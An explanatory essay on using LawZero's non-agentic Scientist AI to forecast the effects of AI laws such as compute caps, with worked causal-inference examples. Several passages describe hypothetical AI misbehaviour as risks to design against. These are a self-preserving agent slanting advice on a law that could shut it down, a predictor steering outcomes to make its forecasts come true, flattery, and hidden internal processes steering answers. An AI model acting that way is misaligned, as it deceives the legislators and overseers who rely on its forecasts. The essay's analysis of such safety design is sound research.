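# Using a non-agentic AI predictor to forecast the effects of AI regulation

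## Forecasting risk under a stated policy

A policy forecast is the probability of a future outcome given that a government adopts a named policy. Governments already use such forecasts when they estimate unemployment under a higher minimum wage or infections under a school closure. In the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), the outcomes of most concern are unprecedented catastrophes, so nobody can estimate a rule's effect on them from past records. One possible source of forecasts is a non-agentic predictor, an AI system that answers questions with probabilities and has no goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded, are developing such a system, which they call the Scientist AI.

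A legislator who wants to reduce AI risk might consider three policies. A compute cap legally limits the computing power that anyone may use to train or run AI systems. An agent licence is a permit that a developer must hold before building or deploying an AI system that acts autonomously. A development pause stops developers from building more capable AI systems for a set time or until stated conditions hold.

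### Why one risk figure does not rank the policies

Suppose an adviser tells the legislator that the risk of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years is 9 percent. Figures like this are common. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from superhuman AI, including human extinction, above 10 percent. Such a figure is a good reason to put the subject on the agenda, but it doesn't help the legislator choose between a cap, a licence and a pause.

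The trouble is that the 9 percent is already an average over the policies that might pass. Anyone who forecasts the next ten years has to allow for futures in which the legislature does nothing and futures in which it acts. To keep the arithmetic simple, imagine that the legislators draw lots, with a 70 percent chance of no new rule and a 10 percent chance of each of the three policies. The overall risk is then 0.7 times the risk with no new rule, plus 0.1 times the risk under each policy. Very different sets of risks produce the same total, as these invented figures show (all in percent):

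| Situation | No new rule | Compute cap | Agent licence | Development pause | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cap works best | 10 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| The licence works best | 10 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| No policy matters | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Every policy backfires | 8 | 13 | 10 | 11 | 9 |

For a legislator who cares only about this risk, the right vote differs from row to row, and in the bottom row it is to reject every rule. A rule can backfire if, for example, it moves development to countries with weaker safeguards. Knowing for certain that the overall figure was exactly 9.0 percent would not help the legislator choose, because it would not show which row describes the real world.

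The legislator needs the four middle columns, or at least the differences between them. A forecaster who overstates every risk by the same two points still gets the differences right and ranks the policies correctly. But forecasting the differences requires knowing something about what the policies do, which a forecaster doesn't need to get the overall figure right.

### Kinds of forecast

Unlike the lottery in that example, whatever leads a real legislature to pass a law may also affect the risk. The phrase "the risk if the cap passes" therefore has two readings, which can lead to opposite conclusions.

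A medical example illustrates the difference. A hospital has 1,000 patients with the same disease, 200 severely ill and 800 mildly ill. Without treatment, 60 percent of the severe cases and 4 percent of the mild cases die. A drug lowers these rates to 40 percent and 2 percent. The doctors give it to 100 patients in each group, which is half of the severe cases but only one in eight of the mild cases.

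An **unconditional forecast**, written P(Y), is the probability of the outcome Y with no treatment or policy specified. In the hospital, 130 of the 1,000 patients die, so P(death) is 13 percent. The legislator's 9 percent is also an unconditional forecast.

A **conditional forecast**, written P(Y | A), is the probability of outcome Y in cases where A happens to occur. Of the 200 patients who receive the drug, 42 die (21 percent), compared with 88 of the 800 who do not (11 percent). Both figures are accurate, but a reader who mistook them for the effect of the drug would conclude that it nearly doubles the death rate.

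An **interventional forecast**, written P(Y | do(A)), is the probability of outcome Y if someone set A directly, regardless of what normally determines it, and left the rest of the world to run as before. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If the hospital gave the drug to all 1,000 patients, 80 patients with severe cases and 16 with mild cases would die, so P(death | do(drug)) is 9.6 percent. If it withheld the drug from everybody, 152 would die, or 15.2 percent, so the drug cuts deaths by more than a third.

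The conditional figures mislead because severity is a confounder, a factor that influences both who gets the drug and who dies. Alarm about AI could be a confounder in forecasts about regulation. A legislature is more likely to pass a compute cap after a frightening accident, and a world with frightening accidents is probably one in which AI is more dangerous. P(catastrophe | cap) could then exceed P(catastrophe) even if the cap lowers the risk, much as the treated patients die more often than the untreated ones.

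A **counterfactual** is a claim about what would have happened under another choice, given what did happen. An example is the claim that a severely ill patient who received the drug and survived would have died without it. Of the 100 severe patients on the drug, 60 survive, and 40 would have survived without it. So 20 of the 60 survivors lived because of the drug, and the chance that she is one of them is one in three. This calculation also assumes that the drug never kills anyone who would have survived without it. No hospital can test that assumption directly, because it never sees the same patient both with and without treatment.

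Before a vote, legislators want interventional forecasts. Counterfactuals are useful afterwards, for example when an inquiry asks whether a cap that parliament rejected would have prevented a particular accident. "Policy forecast" covers both conditional and interventional forecasts about a named policy, and much confusion comes from giving a conditional forecast to someone who asked for an interventional one.

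### What a non-agentic predictor is

In AI research, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals. Bengio and colleagues break agency into three ingredients: intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the range of actions open to the system) and goal-directedness (behaviour that favours some outcomes over others). *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the examples of a weighing scale, which has almost no affordances because it can only display a weight, and a chess engine, which is goal-directed because it is built to prefer winning to losing. Each ingredient comes in degrees. A non-agentic system has few affordances and, above all, little goal-directedness, but it can still be intelligent.

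The Scientist AI is meant to be as intelligent as possible without being an agent. Its core, the Predictor, takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. A given body of data and set of starting assumptions determine one correct probability, which the Predictor is meant to approximate, so it should have no latitude in choosing its answer.

Unlike the Predictor, today's chatbots learn first to imitate human writing and then to produce answers that people approve of. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) traces two problems to this training. A system that imitates people may pick up the purposes behind their writing, and training for approval can produce flattery. A legislator who reveals that she favours a pause might get a forecast biased in favour of the pause. A model trained only to continue text estimates how likely people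 are to write a sentence, and "AI will never surpass humans" may be common in the training data whether or not it is true. The Predictor, by contrast, has to treat that sentence as a claim someone made and separately estimate whether the claim is true.

Using a predictor that is not an agent matters more when deciding whether to license AI agents than in most forecasting tasks, such as predicting the weather. A capable agent that had acquired a goal of self-preservation would be a poor adviser on a law that could switch it off. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) separates predicting what agents will do from being an agent that shades its predictions to influence events, and aims to do the first without the second. Its main device is consequence-invariance, the rule that training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers bring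 about. A system trained this way should have no stake in which outcome follows, which the paper calls being "disinterested".

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers depend only on its data, its starting assumptions and the kind of model it is, and not on any preference about the answers' effects. An honest Predictor can still be wrong because it has too little data, a bad starting assumption or too little computing power. The 2026 safety argument covers hidden goals inside the Predictor, but not these honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people. The paper argues for accuracy separately, on further assumptions. A legislator who accepted the safety argument in full would therefore have grounds to think that a forecast about the compute cap was not slanted, but would still need another reason to think it was correct.

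### The Scientist AI project

Bengio and 12 co-authors set out the idea in February 2025, in the *Superintelligent Agents* paper. The paper argues for it without equations and names three main uses: speeding up scientific research, serving as a guardrail that checks the proposed actions of AI agents, and helping researchers build more advanced AI safely. It does not list advising legislators, but the sample questions in Fornasiere and colleagues' work include whether a policy would reduce carbon emissions.

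The guardrail already needs something close to an interventional forecast. To decide whether to block an agent's action, it estimates the probability that carrying out the action would cause harm. The question has the same form for a law, but a guardrail would face many similar actions, often with results that show up soon, whereas a national compute cap is a single event whose effects might take a decade to appear.

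Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reported a staff of 15 and $30 million in funding, enough for about 18 months. A Gates Foundation grant raised the total above US$35 million that August, according to Hemmadi's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (2025).

In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration that named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that the two countries would provide up to C$300 million, several times what it had raised by the previous summer. A Canadian government release of 3 November confirms that both countries announced investments but gives no amount (Innovation, Science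 and Economic Development Canada, *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships*, 2026).

The scientific output so far consists mainly of designs and arguments. The formal safety case appeared in July 2026 and contains a proof that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. LawZero proposes experiments to test those assumptions. Training also depends on a step that separates claims from facts in the data. Bengio and colleagues specify what this step must achieve but do not supply a finished algorithm for it. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale.

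No finished Scientist AI exists as of early December 2026, so nobody can yet ask one about the compute cap and examine its answer. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a book excerpt published in November, gives 2027 as the date for the first demonstrations of working products and describes the guardrail as the system's first use.

### What such forecasts would have to achieve

Whether legislators should want policy forecasts from a non-agentic predictor depends on three questions, and a good safety argument settles none of them.

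It is unclear whether anyone can make these forecasts. The hospital could work out the effect of its drug because it had hundreds of patients, some treated and some not, and knew how ill each one was. A global pause can be tried in only one world, and there is no agreed measure of how dangerous that world was beforehand. A predictor would have to infer the effect from theory, partial analogies and data about smaller interventions.

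These forecasts are hard to check. If the legislature rejects the cap, no one can ever compare the forecast of risk under the cap with an outcome. Even if the cap passes, a decade without a catastrophe would be likely whether the risk was 4 percent or 13 percent, so it would be weak evidence for choosing between those figures.

Four probabilities are more useful to a legislator than a single figure only if the differences between them are real and the legislator understands what they mean. A spurious gap of three percentage points between the probabilities for the licence and the pause could do more damage than admitting that nobody knows the difference.

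For now, the evidence on all three questions has to come from causal and statistical theory, current language models, human forecasters and the record of past policies. This evidence is about how hard the task is, and only indirectly about how well LawZero's system would perform it.

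## How the Scientist AI would answer a policy question

Suppose the legislator's staff ask for the probability that a major AI-caused disaster occurs by 2032, given do(training compute is capped from 2027). LawZero expects such questions. The carbon-emissions example from Fornasiere and colleagues is also about what a policy would do.

The July 2026 safety paper by Bengio and colleagues has the most detailed design, which divides the work into preparing the data, predicting, and deciding what to release. In principle, the compute-cap question could go through much of this process, but several steps rely on parts that LawZero has not yet designed or that it designed for another purpose.

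### Stating the question

The Predictor works with statement-variables, each of which pairs a sentence about the world with a value of 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" qualifies, but "Hello!" does not because it is neither true nor false. In the staff's query, the statement is "a major AI-caused disaster occurs by 2032" and the context contains the do-expression about the cap.

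Both parts are still vague. The staff have not said how many deaths make a disaster major, or whether "capped" means a treaty with inspectors or a national law that nobody enforces. The 2026 design requires the Predictor to treat this ambiguity as uncertainty rather than settle confidently on one reading. That is sensible for spotting possible harm but awkward for assessing a bill. If the risk is 4 percent under an enforced cap and 10 percent under an unenforced one, a Predictor that assigns equal probability to both readings returns 7 percent, which is wrong for either law. The staff would do better to include the bill's text in the context.

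### Claims and facts in the training data

Before training, a step called contextualization turns every source into one of two kinds of record. Direct measurements, proven statements and program outputs become factual observations. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place.

A trade association might tell a parliamentary committee that a compute cap would drive AI development overseas, while a safety researcher testifies that the cap would halve the risk. The dataset would record as fact only that each witness made their claim. During training, the system must also treat each claim as a latent variable, a statement whose truth nobody has observed and whose probability the Predictor has to estimate.

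This matters for lobbying, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the claim that development would move overseas starts at 50 percent. The association would make the claim with 95 percent probability if it were true and 90 percent if it were false, because its members oppose the cap either way. Its testimony therefore raises the claim's probability to only about 51 percent. An independent study that would report such a move 80 percent of the time if it were real, and 20 percent if it weren't, would raise the probability from 50 to 80 percent. Repeating the testimony should add little. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with posts claiming the Earth is flat, and expect a model trained on contextualized data to learn mainly about the people who post them.

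Nearly everything known about AI policy would enter the dataset as communication acts, including company disclosures, incident reports, expert surveys and histories of earlier laws. Purely factual records, such as benchmark results, contain little information about a law's effects. Bengio and colleagues discuss the worry that the Predictor will answer factual questions badly in fields where its data contain few such records. They reply that facts usually explain many claims at once, so a model that compresses the data well will learn to represent them. They also argue that language is regular enough for the model to apply the distinction between facts and claims in new fields. They present both points as assumptions to test.

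Designers also have some discretion over what counts as a claim and what counts as a fact. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, but treats a prediction of 1.5°C of warming by 2035 as a communication act. The safety paper lets the pipeline's designers give some scientific statements factual status. Few people would object to this for smoking. But "limits on chip sales slow AI development" is also a causal claim that might have studies supporting it, and a designer who labeled it a fact would settle part of the compute-cap question before training began. The paper has no rule for deciding such cases because the algorithm for contextualization is unfinished.

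### Averaging over rival causal models

A causal model W specifies each variable's direct causes and an equation that determines its value from those causes and random noise. Many such models can explain the same data. The Predictor's target is a posterior over all of them. The prior favours short descriptions, halving a model's weight for each extra bit, and the posterior then gives more weight to models that fit the data better.

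The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues explains in words how to get from weighted theories to an answer: take the prediction of every theory and average them by posterior weight. For a policy A and an outcome Y, that becomes

P(Y | do(A)) = Σ P(W | data) × P(Y | W, do(A)),

where the sum runs over the causal models W. To find the last term, a modeller deletes the equation that normally determines whether a cap exists, sets "training compute is capped" to true, and lets the other equations run. The weights depend on the data alone. News that a legislature had actually passed a cap would shift them, because some models make that event likelier than others, but setting the cap by intervention leaves them unchanged.

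Here is the calculation with three invented models of AI risk:

| Model | Starting weight | Relative fit to the data | Posterior weight | Risk without cap | Risk with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs cause most of the danger | 4/7 | 5 | 50% | 12% | 4% |
| Better algorithms soon make up for the cap | 2/7 | 6 | 30% | 10% | 9% |
| The cap moves development to less careful countries | 1/7 | 8 | 20% | 6% | 11% |
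| Weighted average | | | | 10.2% | 6.9% |

With the cap, the average risk is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 11 = 6.9 percent. Without it, the same weights give 10.2 percent, so the forecast is that the cap lowers the risk by 3.3 points. A legislator should probably see each model's row as well as the average, because under one model, which has a fifth of the weight, the cap raises the risk by five points.

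The weights deserve as much scrutiny as the risks. In the table, the model in which development moves abroad fits the data best, but it has the lowest posterior weight because its description is two bits longer than that of the model about large training runs. If all three models had started with equal weights, the averages would be 8.5 percent with the cap and 8.8 percent without, and nearly all of the cap's benefit would disappear. Two bits is a tiny difference in length, and it could come solely from the language used to write down the theories. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues called the choice of that language an important question and left open whether the Bayesian approach is neutral enough between theories.

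Plentiful data normally outweigh a difference of two bits. But these models disagree mostly about what happens under a cap, and if nobody has tried one, the data may barely distinguish them.

### Interventions on answers and on laws

Most of the do-expressions in the 2026 paper address the problem that a published forecast can change the event it is about. The design therefore treats the system's released answers as variables in the causal model. Under Requirement 3.28, the Predictor must correctly answer questions about what would happen if the system released a particular answer to a particular query, but there is no equivalent requirement for laws.

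The training method might still carry over to policy questions. Bengio and colleagues suggest showing the Predictor do-statements generated from fragments of causal models, and toy cases in which a forecast affects the outcome it predicts. Those fragments could also include taxes, bans and compute caps, though the paper doesn't suggest this. Fornasiere and colleagues describe evaluating such hypotheticals accurately as an open problem, even when they concern the system's own answers.

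The paper's formal results on accuracy also do not yet cover P(disaster | do(cap)). They apply to queries built from statements joined by "and" and "not", and do-expressions fall outside that language (Remark 3.30). The compute-cap question is still meaningful, since a causal model has an equation for the cap that somebody could overwrite. The paper sketches a repair that would replace an intervention with ordinary conditioning on a variable that records how an outcome would respond to each possible setting of its cause, but it leaves the details for later work.

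One secondary source makes the design look closer to policy forecasting than it is. United Nations University's *Beyond AGI*, a summary of the 2025 paper, describes "counterfactual training", in which models learn to predict the results of hypothetical interventions, such as the effect of mask mandates on infection rates. The research plan in the 2025 paper contains no mask example and no training on policies. It does propose training the question-answering network on synthetic data drawn from the world model, and letting users ask what would happen if the AI's output had no influence on the world. The closest match to counterfactual training is a procedure for choosing informative experiments, in which the system samples a theory and then simulates an experiment's result as if that theory were true. Simulating a law instead of an experiment would be a natural extension, but it comes from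 the summary, not the 2025 paper.

### The Explainer

Nobody can sum over every causal model, so the Predictor is a neural network that approximates the answer. It can respond immediately or work more slowly with the Explainer, a second trained component that proposes latent statements relevant to the query. The Predictor then estimates how likely those statements are to be true, and the system averages its answer over the possibilities.

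For the compute cap, the Explainer might generate the claim "developers keep training above the limit in countries outside the agreement". Suppose the Predictor assigns this claim a 40 percent probability under the cap, and disaster a 12 percent probability if the claim is true and 3.5 percent if it is false. The weighted average is 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 3.5 = 6.9 percent, the same as the sum over the three models. If the network's immediate answer had been 4 percent, it would have been inconsistent with this result, and training penalises such inconsistencies.

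The explanation could be the most useful part of the design for a legislator. She may have no view on whether 6.9 percent is right, but she can ask a trade official whether 40 percent is a reasonable figure for training outside the agreement. However, the explanation includes only what the Explainer proposes. If it never proposes chip smuggling, she will not see that factor in the explanation, and the forecast will account for it only as far as the network does so implicitly.

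The system could also report how precisely it has approximated the posterior. A user can ask about the statement "the posterior probability lies between 6 and 8 percent", which is true or false given the data and the prior, although the Predictor may lack the computing power to determine which. Small errors matter more when comparing policies. If each forecast may be off by one percentage point in either direction, the difference between two forecasts may be off by two. An error that large could account for all of an estimated benefit of 0.3 points, but not one of 3.3 points.

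### The guardrail and the option of no answer

Before the system releases the 6.9 percent figure, software around the Predictor checks whether releasing it would cause harm. The designers choose a harmful event in advance. The Predictor estimates the log-odds of that event, ln(p / (1 − p)), once assuming the system releases the answer and once assuming it withholds it. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by a set threshold or more, the system returns "noprediction" instead. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would, but also a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system withholds the 55 percent figure.

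A policy forecast does harm or good mostly by changing votes, so the guardrail could withhold one because of how legislators would react to it. Suppose the designers have chosen the AI disaster itself as the harmful event. Legislators already know that the risk without a cap is 10.2 percent, and they expect a cap to bring it well below the forecast figure of 6.9 percent. If publishing that figure cut the chance of the cap passing from 80 to 40 percent, and had no other effect, the risk of disaster would rise from about 7.6 to 8.9 percent, an increase of 0.18 in log-odds. With a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail would withhold the forecast even though it was honest and quite possibly correct.

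The Predictor is disinterested, but it is part of a system that weighs consequences when deciding what to publish. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and require that the criteria be explicit and open to audit. This arrangement seems right for a question about toxins, but in a legislature it would let whoever defines harm and sets the threshold decide which accurate forecasts the members see. That selection could mislead them even if every figure in it was correct.

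The design is also based on the assumption that giving no answer is the cautious choice. According to the paper describing the design, cases where silence carries its own risks need a separate analysis. A vote on a compute cap is such a case, because the members will vote with or without a forecast.

Restrictions on access might also be a problem. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that members of the public should be able to ask only factual questions, not questions about how agents would behave, because a user could ask what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. But the effect of a compute cap depends on how companies, smugglers and foreign governments would behave, so a strict rule would block the follow-up questions that a legislator most needs to ask. Legislatures would probably need less restricted access.

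### Why the Predictor should have no favourite policy

A forecaster with a stake in the vote has a motive to bias its forecasts. A desire for approval can create that stake, but so can a reward for accuracy. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues pointed out that a system maximising the long-term accuracy of its predictions might benefit from making the world more predictable. A development pause would probably do that, so such a system would have an incentive to make the pause look attractive. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who forecasts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then throws the game to make his forecast correct.

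Consequence-invariance is supposed to remove motives like these. Training compares the Predictor's answers with a target that depends only on the prior and a fixed set of past data. Neither the actual nor the expected consequences of an answer may affect the training objective, the updates to the network or the choice among saved versions of it. So LawZero could not select the version whose published forecasts had proved most accurate, but it could add the outcomes to a later dataset as ordinary records and train a new Predictor on them.

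The Predictor can still learn about consequences. It needs to, because answering a question about a cap requires forecasting the cap's effects, and training may penalize it for forecasting them badly.

Bengio and colleagues also state the idea mathematically. They shuffle possible futures without changing the past or any prior probabilities, for example by reversing the results of future coin tosses. A consequence-invariant training process treats a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike. In the paper's toy example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast affects the odds of each step. A Predictor that obeys the symmetry cannot steer the marker towards a chosen point on the right, because it would have to steer it equally strongly towards the matching point on the left. It could still steer the marker to the centre, because the centre is its own mirror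 image.

A world with a compute cap may not have a mirror image in this sense. According to the paper, the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the query language can express, which the paper does not analyse, and the formal condition is hard to verify by observing a system's behaviour. The plain rule against rewarding consequences is easier for an outsider to audit, and a legislator would probably have to rely on it.

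Even with perfect compliance with the rule, a forecast could still be slanted. One possible source is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, the difficulty of making sure that a model's answers reflect what it has represented internally. The Explainer puts part of the reasoning into sentences that people can check. But Bengio and colleagues accept that some internal representations may never be put into words, and that a hidden process in the network could, in principle, give coherent explanations while steering important answers.

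A more mundane risk is that someone could engineer the prior, or choose the data, so that an honest Predictor gives the answer they want. Contextualization offers some protection against false claims because it stores them as claims. It protects much less against a collection of true records that includes every failed technology ban and omits every successful one. The paper assumes that nobody has curated the data adversarially and places such attacks outside its scope.

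### How far the safety result reaches

In the 2026 paper's proof, a Predictor is "dangerous" if, even with the guardrail in place, its answers would raise the log-odds of the chosen harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. By the theorem, the chance that training produces such a Predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and the second is the most by which training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small but say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

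The paper's case that only a small share of Predictors would cause severe harm rests on harms that require many coordinated errors. In its example, a Predictor serves as a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 users, each with 100 critical moments in their conversations, the Predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 moments in the same direction. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10^−20,000. This figure is meant only to illustrate the scale.

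One wrong answer is enough to slant a forecast about a compute cap, and the chance of that is one in 100 by the same rough arithmetic. The argument also covers harms that require very large errors, but an error of 3.3 points would erase the cap's whole advantage in the three-model example. The theorem therefore offers little reassurance about a single forecast made before a single vote, and the main reason to expect no slant is the absence of a motive.

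The theorem also measures danger against the posterior rather than the truth. If the data contained so little about development moving abroad that the posterior underestimated the problem, a Predictor that matched the posterior would underestimate it too, and that error would not count as a fault under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a separate question whether the posterior reflects the hazards that matter.

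The paper argues that as computing power and data grow without limit, the Predictor's confident errors become rare among the questions people ask, though individual ones can remain. It compares these errors to well-established scientific theories that fail when an experiment reaches conditions nobody has tested. The first worldwide compute cap would create such conditions. The Predictor could forecast the cap's effects only if the mechanisms that operate under a cap were already at work, and visible, in data from a world without one.

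## Why risk "if the policy passes" is not the effect of the policy

A compute cap can look harmful for the same reason the hospital's drug can. In the invented example below, the cap lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe in all circumstances, yet catastrophes are more common in futures with a cap than in those without one.

Before the vote, an alarming AI incident happens with probability 0.3. The legislature passes a cap with probability 0.8 after an incident and 0.1 otherwise. An incident is also a sign that AI is dangerous. After one, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent without a cap and 12 percent with one. If there is no incident, the risks are 4 percent and 2.4 percent. The cap therefore cuts the risk by 40 percent in either case. Across 100,000 possible futures, the numbers come out as follows:

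| Future | Number of futures | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, cap | 24,000 | 2,880 | 12% |
| Incident, no cap | 6,000 | 1,200 | 20% |
| No incident, cap | 7,000 | 168 | 2.4% |
| No incident, no cap | 63,000 | 2,520 | 4% |

The cap passes in 31,000 futures, and 3,048 of those end in catastrophe, so P(catastrophe | cap) is 9.8 percent. The 69,000 futures without a cap contain 3,720 catastrophes, or 5.4 percent. A legislator who mistook these conditional forecasts for the cap's effect would conclude that the cap nearly doubles the risk.

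The interventional forecasts come from imposing the same policy in all 100,000 futures. With the cap, 12 percent of the 30,000 futures with an incident and 2.4 percent of the 70,000 without one end in catastrophe, for a total of 5,280 catastrophes, or 5.3 percent. Without the cap, there are 8,800, or 8.8 percent. So the cap lowers the risk by 3.5 percentage points.

Both forecasts for the cap average the same two risks, 12 and 2.4 percent, but with different weights. The conditional forecast gives the incident a weight of 77 percent, its share of the futures with a cap. The interventional forecast gives it 30 percent, its share of all futures. If z stands for whether the incident happened, the two formulas are

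P(Y | A) = Σ P(Y | A, z) × P(z | A)

P(Y | do(A)) = Σ P(Y | A, z) × P(z)

Statisticians call the second formula back-door adjustment. *Directed Information* (2026) explains that a common cause of two variables opens a "back-door path" between them. Here the path runs from the cap back to the incident that prompted it, and then to the catastrophe.

### What the calculation needs

Back-door adjustment works if the forecaster has measured enough of what drives both the vote and the risk to block every back-door path between them. The vote must also be able to go either way in each situation. If legislators always passed a cap after an incident, there would be no record of what happens when an incident occurs and no cap is passed.

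For AI law, polls could measure public alarm, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous current systems are. No test on the data can confirm that the list of confounders is complete. *Bayesian Inference for Confounding Variables and Limited Information* (2025) warns that assuming there are no hidden confounders can produce overly certain posteriors.

Making the forecast on the day of the vote removes part of the problem. By then everyone knows whether there has been a public incident, so a forecaster can compare 12 with 20 percent, or 2.4 with 4 percent, and rank the options correctly. The rest of the problem comes from information that legislators have and the forecaster lacks. If members have had a classified briefing about a near miss, the forecaster will treat a vote for the cap as evidence that something frightening happened.

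Decision markets have the same weakness. In these markets, people bet on an outcome under a stated policy, and the organiser cancels the bets if the government doesn't adopt it. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using these prices to choose policies, a system he calls futarchy. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, objected that the prices don't measure a policy's causal effect. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives the example of a market on nuclear war if President Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would price in both the danger of the zone and what they could infer from the order about his mood and what he might do next.

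Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, replies that the bias arises only when the decision follows from information that appears after traders set the price. He would let insiders trade and would announce the moment of decision just beforehand. A legislature could similarly put everything its members will act on into the Predictor's context and ask for the forecast right before the vote. This is good advice, but it would be hard to follow when members act on secret intelligence or on motives they keep to themselves.

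Another post on Hanson's blog, *Decision Selection Bias*, suggests randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the changes that would otherwise pass. In the example, this lottery would reject the cap in 1,550 of the 31,000 futures where it would have passed. The risk is 16.4 percent in those futures and 9.8 percent in the futures where the cap survives, so comparing the two recovers the cap's 40 percent reduction in risk. The comparison has to use only the futures where the lottery rejected the cap. Adding them to all the other futures without a cap would raise that group's risk only from 5.4 to 5.6 percent.

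A forecaster who trusts the lottery can treat its result as an intervention even if the lottery is held only once. Estimating the size of the effect from data would take many draws, and a legislature that had just voted to prevent a catastrophe would probably not let a lottery overrule it. Regulators could more easily randomise inspections or licence conditions among developers. They would learn how those rules change developers' conduct, but much less about the risk of a worldwide catastrophe, because developers outside the treated group could cause one too.

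In a natural experiment, a chance event replaces the lottery. For example, a court might strike down caps in some countries on procedural grounds unrelated to how dangerous AI is there. For the comparison to work, the ruling would have to affect the risk only through the cap, and there would have to be many such countries. Worldwide outcomes pose the same difficulty as before, so natural experiments are better suited to questions such as whether developers relocate.

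The remaining option is structural knowledge, which means knowing the equations that produce the outcome. *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (2013) describes how a forecaster with this knowledge can simulate a policy by overwriting the equation that normally sets it. This needs no earlier example of the policy, but for a cap, the forecaster must know how computing power turns into capability, how capability turns into danger, and how companies and governments respond. Of these methods, only this one could plausibly handle a worldwide pause, and the Scientist AI would rely on it when averaging over causal models.

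### Whether reading alone can reveal causes

The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset and performs no experiments of its own. Critics object that such a system cannot find the right causal model. If caps and catastrophes occur together, the caps may cause the danger, the danger may prompt the caps, or the records may cover an unrepresentative set of cases. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of the correlation more precise.

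A theorem in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) supports this objection. It shows that passive observations never determine the effects of all interventions without further assumptions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises a related theorem that covers almost all causal models. Neither theorem rules out learning particular effects. Passive data can even identify the whole model under strong enough assumptions, such as linear relationships, no hidden confounders and noise that does not follow a bell curve.

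The cap example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the incident was secret, so that the records show only whether there was a cap and whether there was a catastrophe. Two causal models then fit equally well:

- **Hidden incident:** secret incidents prompt caps and signal danger, and a cap lowers the risk from 8.8 to 5.3 percent.
- **Harmful cap:** there are no incidents, and the cap itself raises the risk from 5.4 to 9.8 percent by driving development to careless countries.

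Both models predict a cap in 31 percent of futures, and they predict that catastrophe follows in 9.8 percent of the futures with a cap and 5.4 percent of those without one. Yet the models imply opposite votes, and we could not tell which is right from records of a million such worlds.

#### Experiments by other people

One reply is that the dataset would include records of what happened when somebody intervened, such as clinical trials, engineering tests and the history of earlier bans, as well as passive observations. Bengio and colleagues also allow for new experiments, which people or the software around the Predictor would run.

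These records help only if they bear on the disputed mechanism. *CIDER-FM* (2026), which describes a system that learns from many kinds of experiment, notes that experiments on other variables can narrow the range of possible effects or leave it unchanged. For example, a study of firms facing a regional limit on data-centre electricity might settle whether a cap drives developers abroad, if those firms resemble AI developers, but a randomised trial of laboratory inspections would not. *Surrogate Outcomes and Transportability* (2018) works out when combining evidence from different experiments and settings identifies an effect. Its method assumes a causal graph, so it requires some causal knowledge to begin with.

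Using the records well is a separate skill, and language models have been uneven at it. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models data on imaginary crystals governed by hidden equations, then asked them to predict one crystal's frequency and state which properties caused which. On problems with six variables, GPT-5.2-high predicted the frequency correctly 92 percent of the time from observation alone, but scored only 0.47 out of 1 for identifying the causal links. When it could also run experiments, its accuracy fell to 80 percent and its score for causal links rose to 0.80. On four-variable problems, ready-made records of good experiments raised the smaller GPT-5-mini's accuracy to 90 percent but lowered its score for causal links.

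The high accuracy from observation corresponds to a good conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if a cap passes. Forecasting the effect of imposing a cap depends on knowing which variables cause which, so a record of accurate ordinary forecasts would be weak grounds for trusting a system to predict that effect. A Predictor trained to explain its data might do better.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, found more encouraging results. They trained an agent only to imitate an expert's recorded experiments on systems of five variables. In the training data, variable D never affected E, but in the tests it did so strongly. The agent discovered the new link and used it almost as well as possible. Written explanations also helped other agents in the study learn from data in which the possible causes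 were perfectly confounded.

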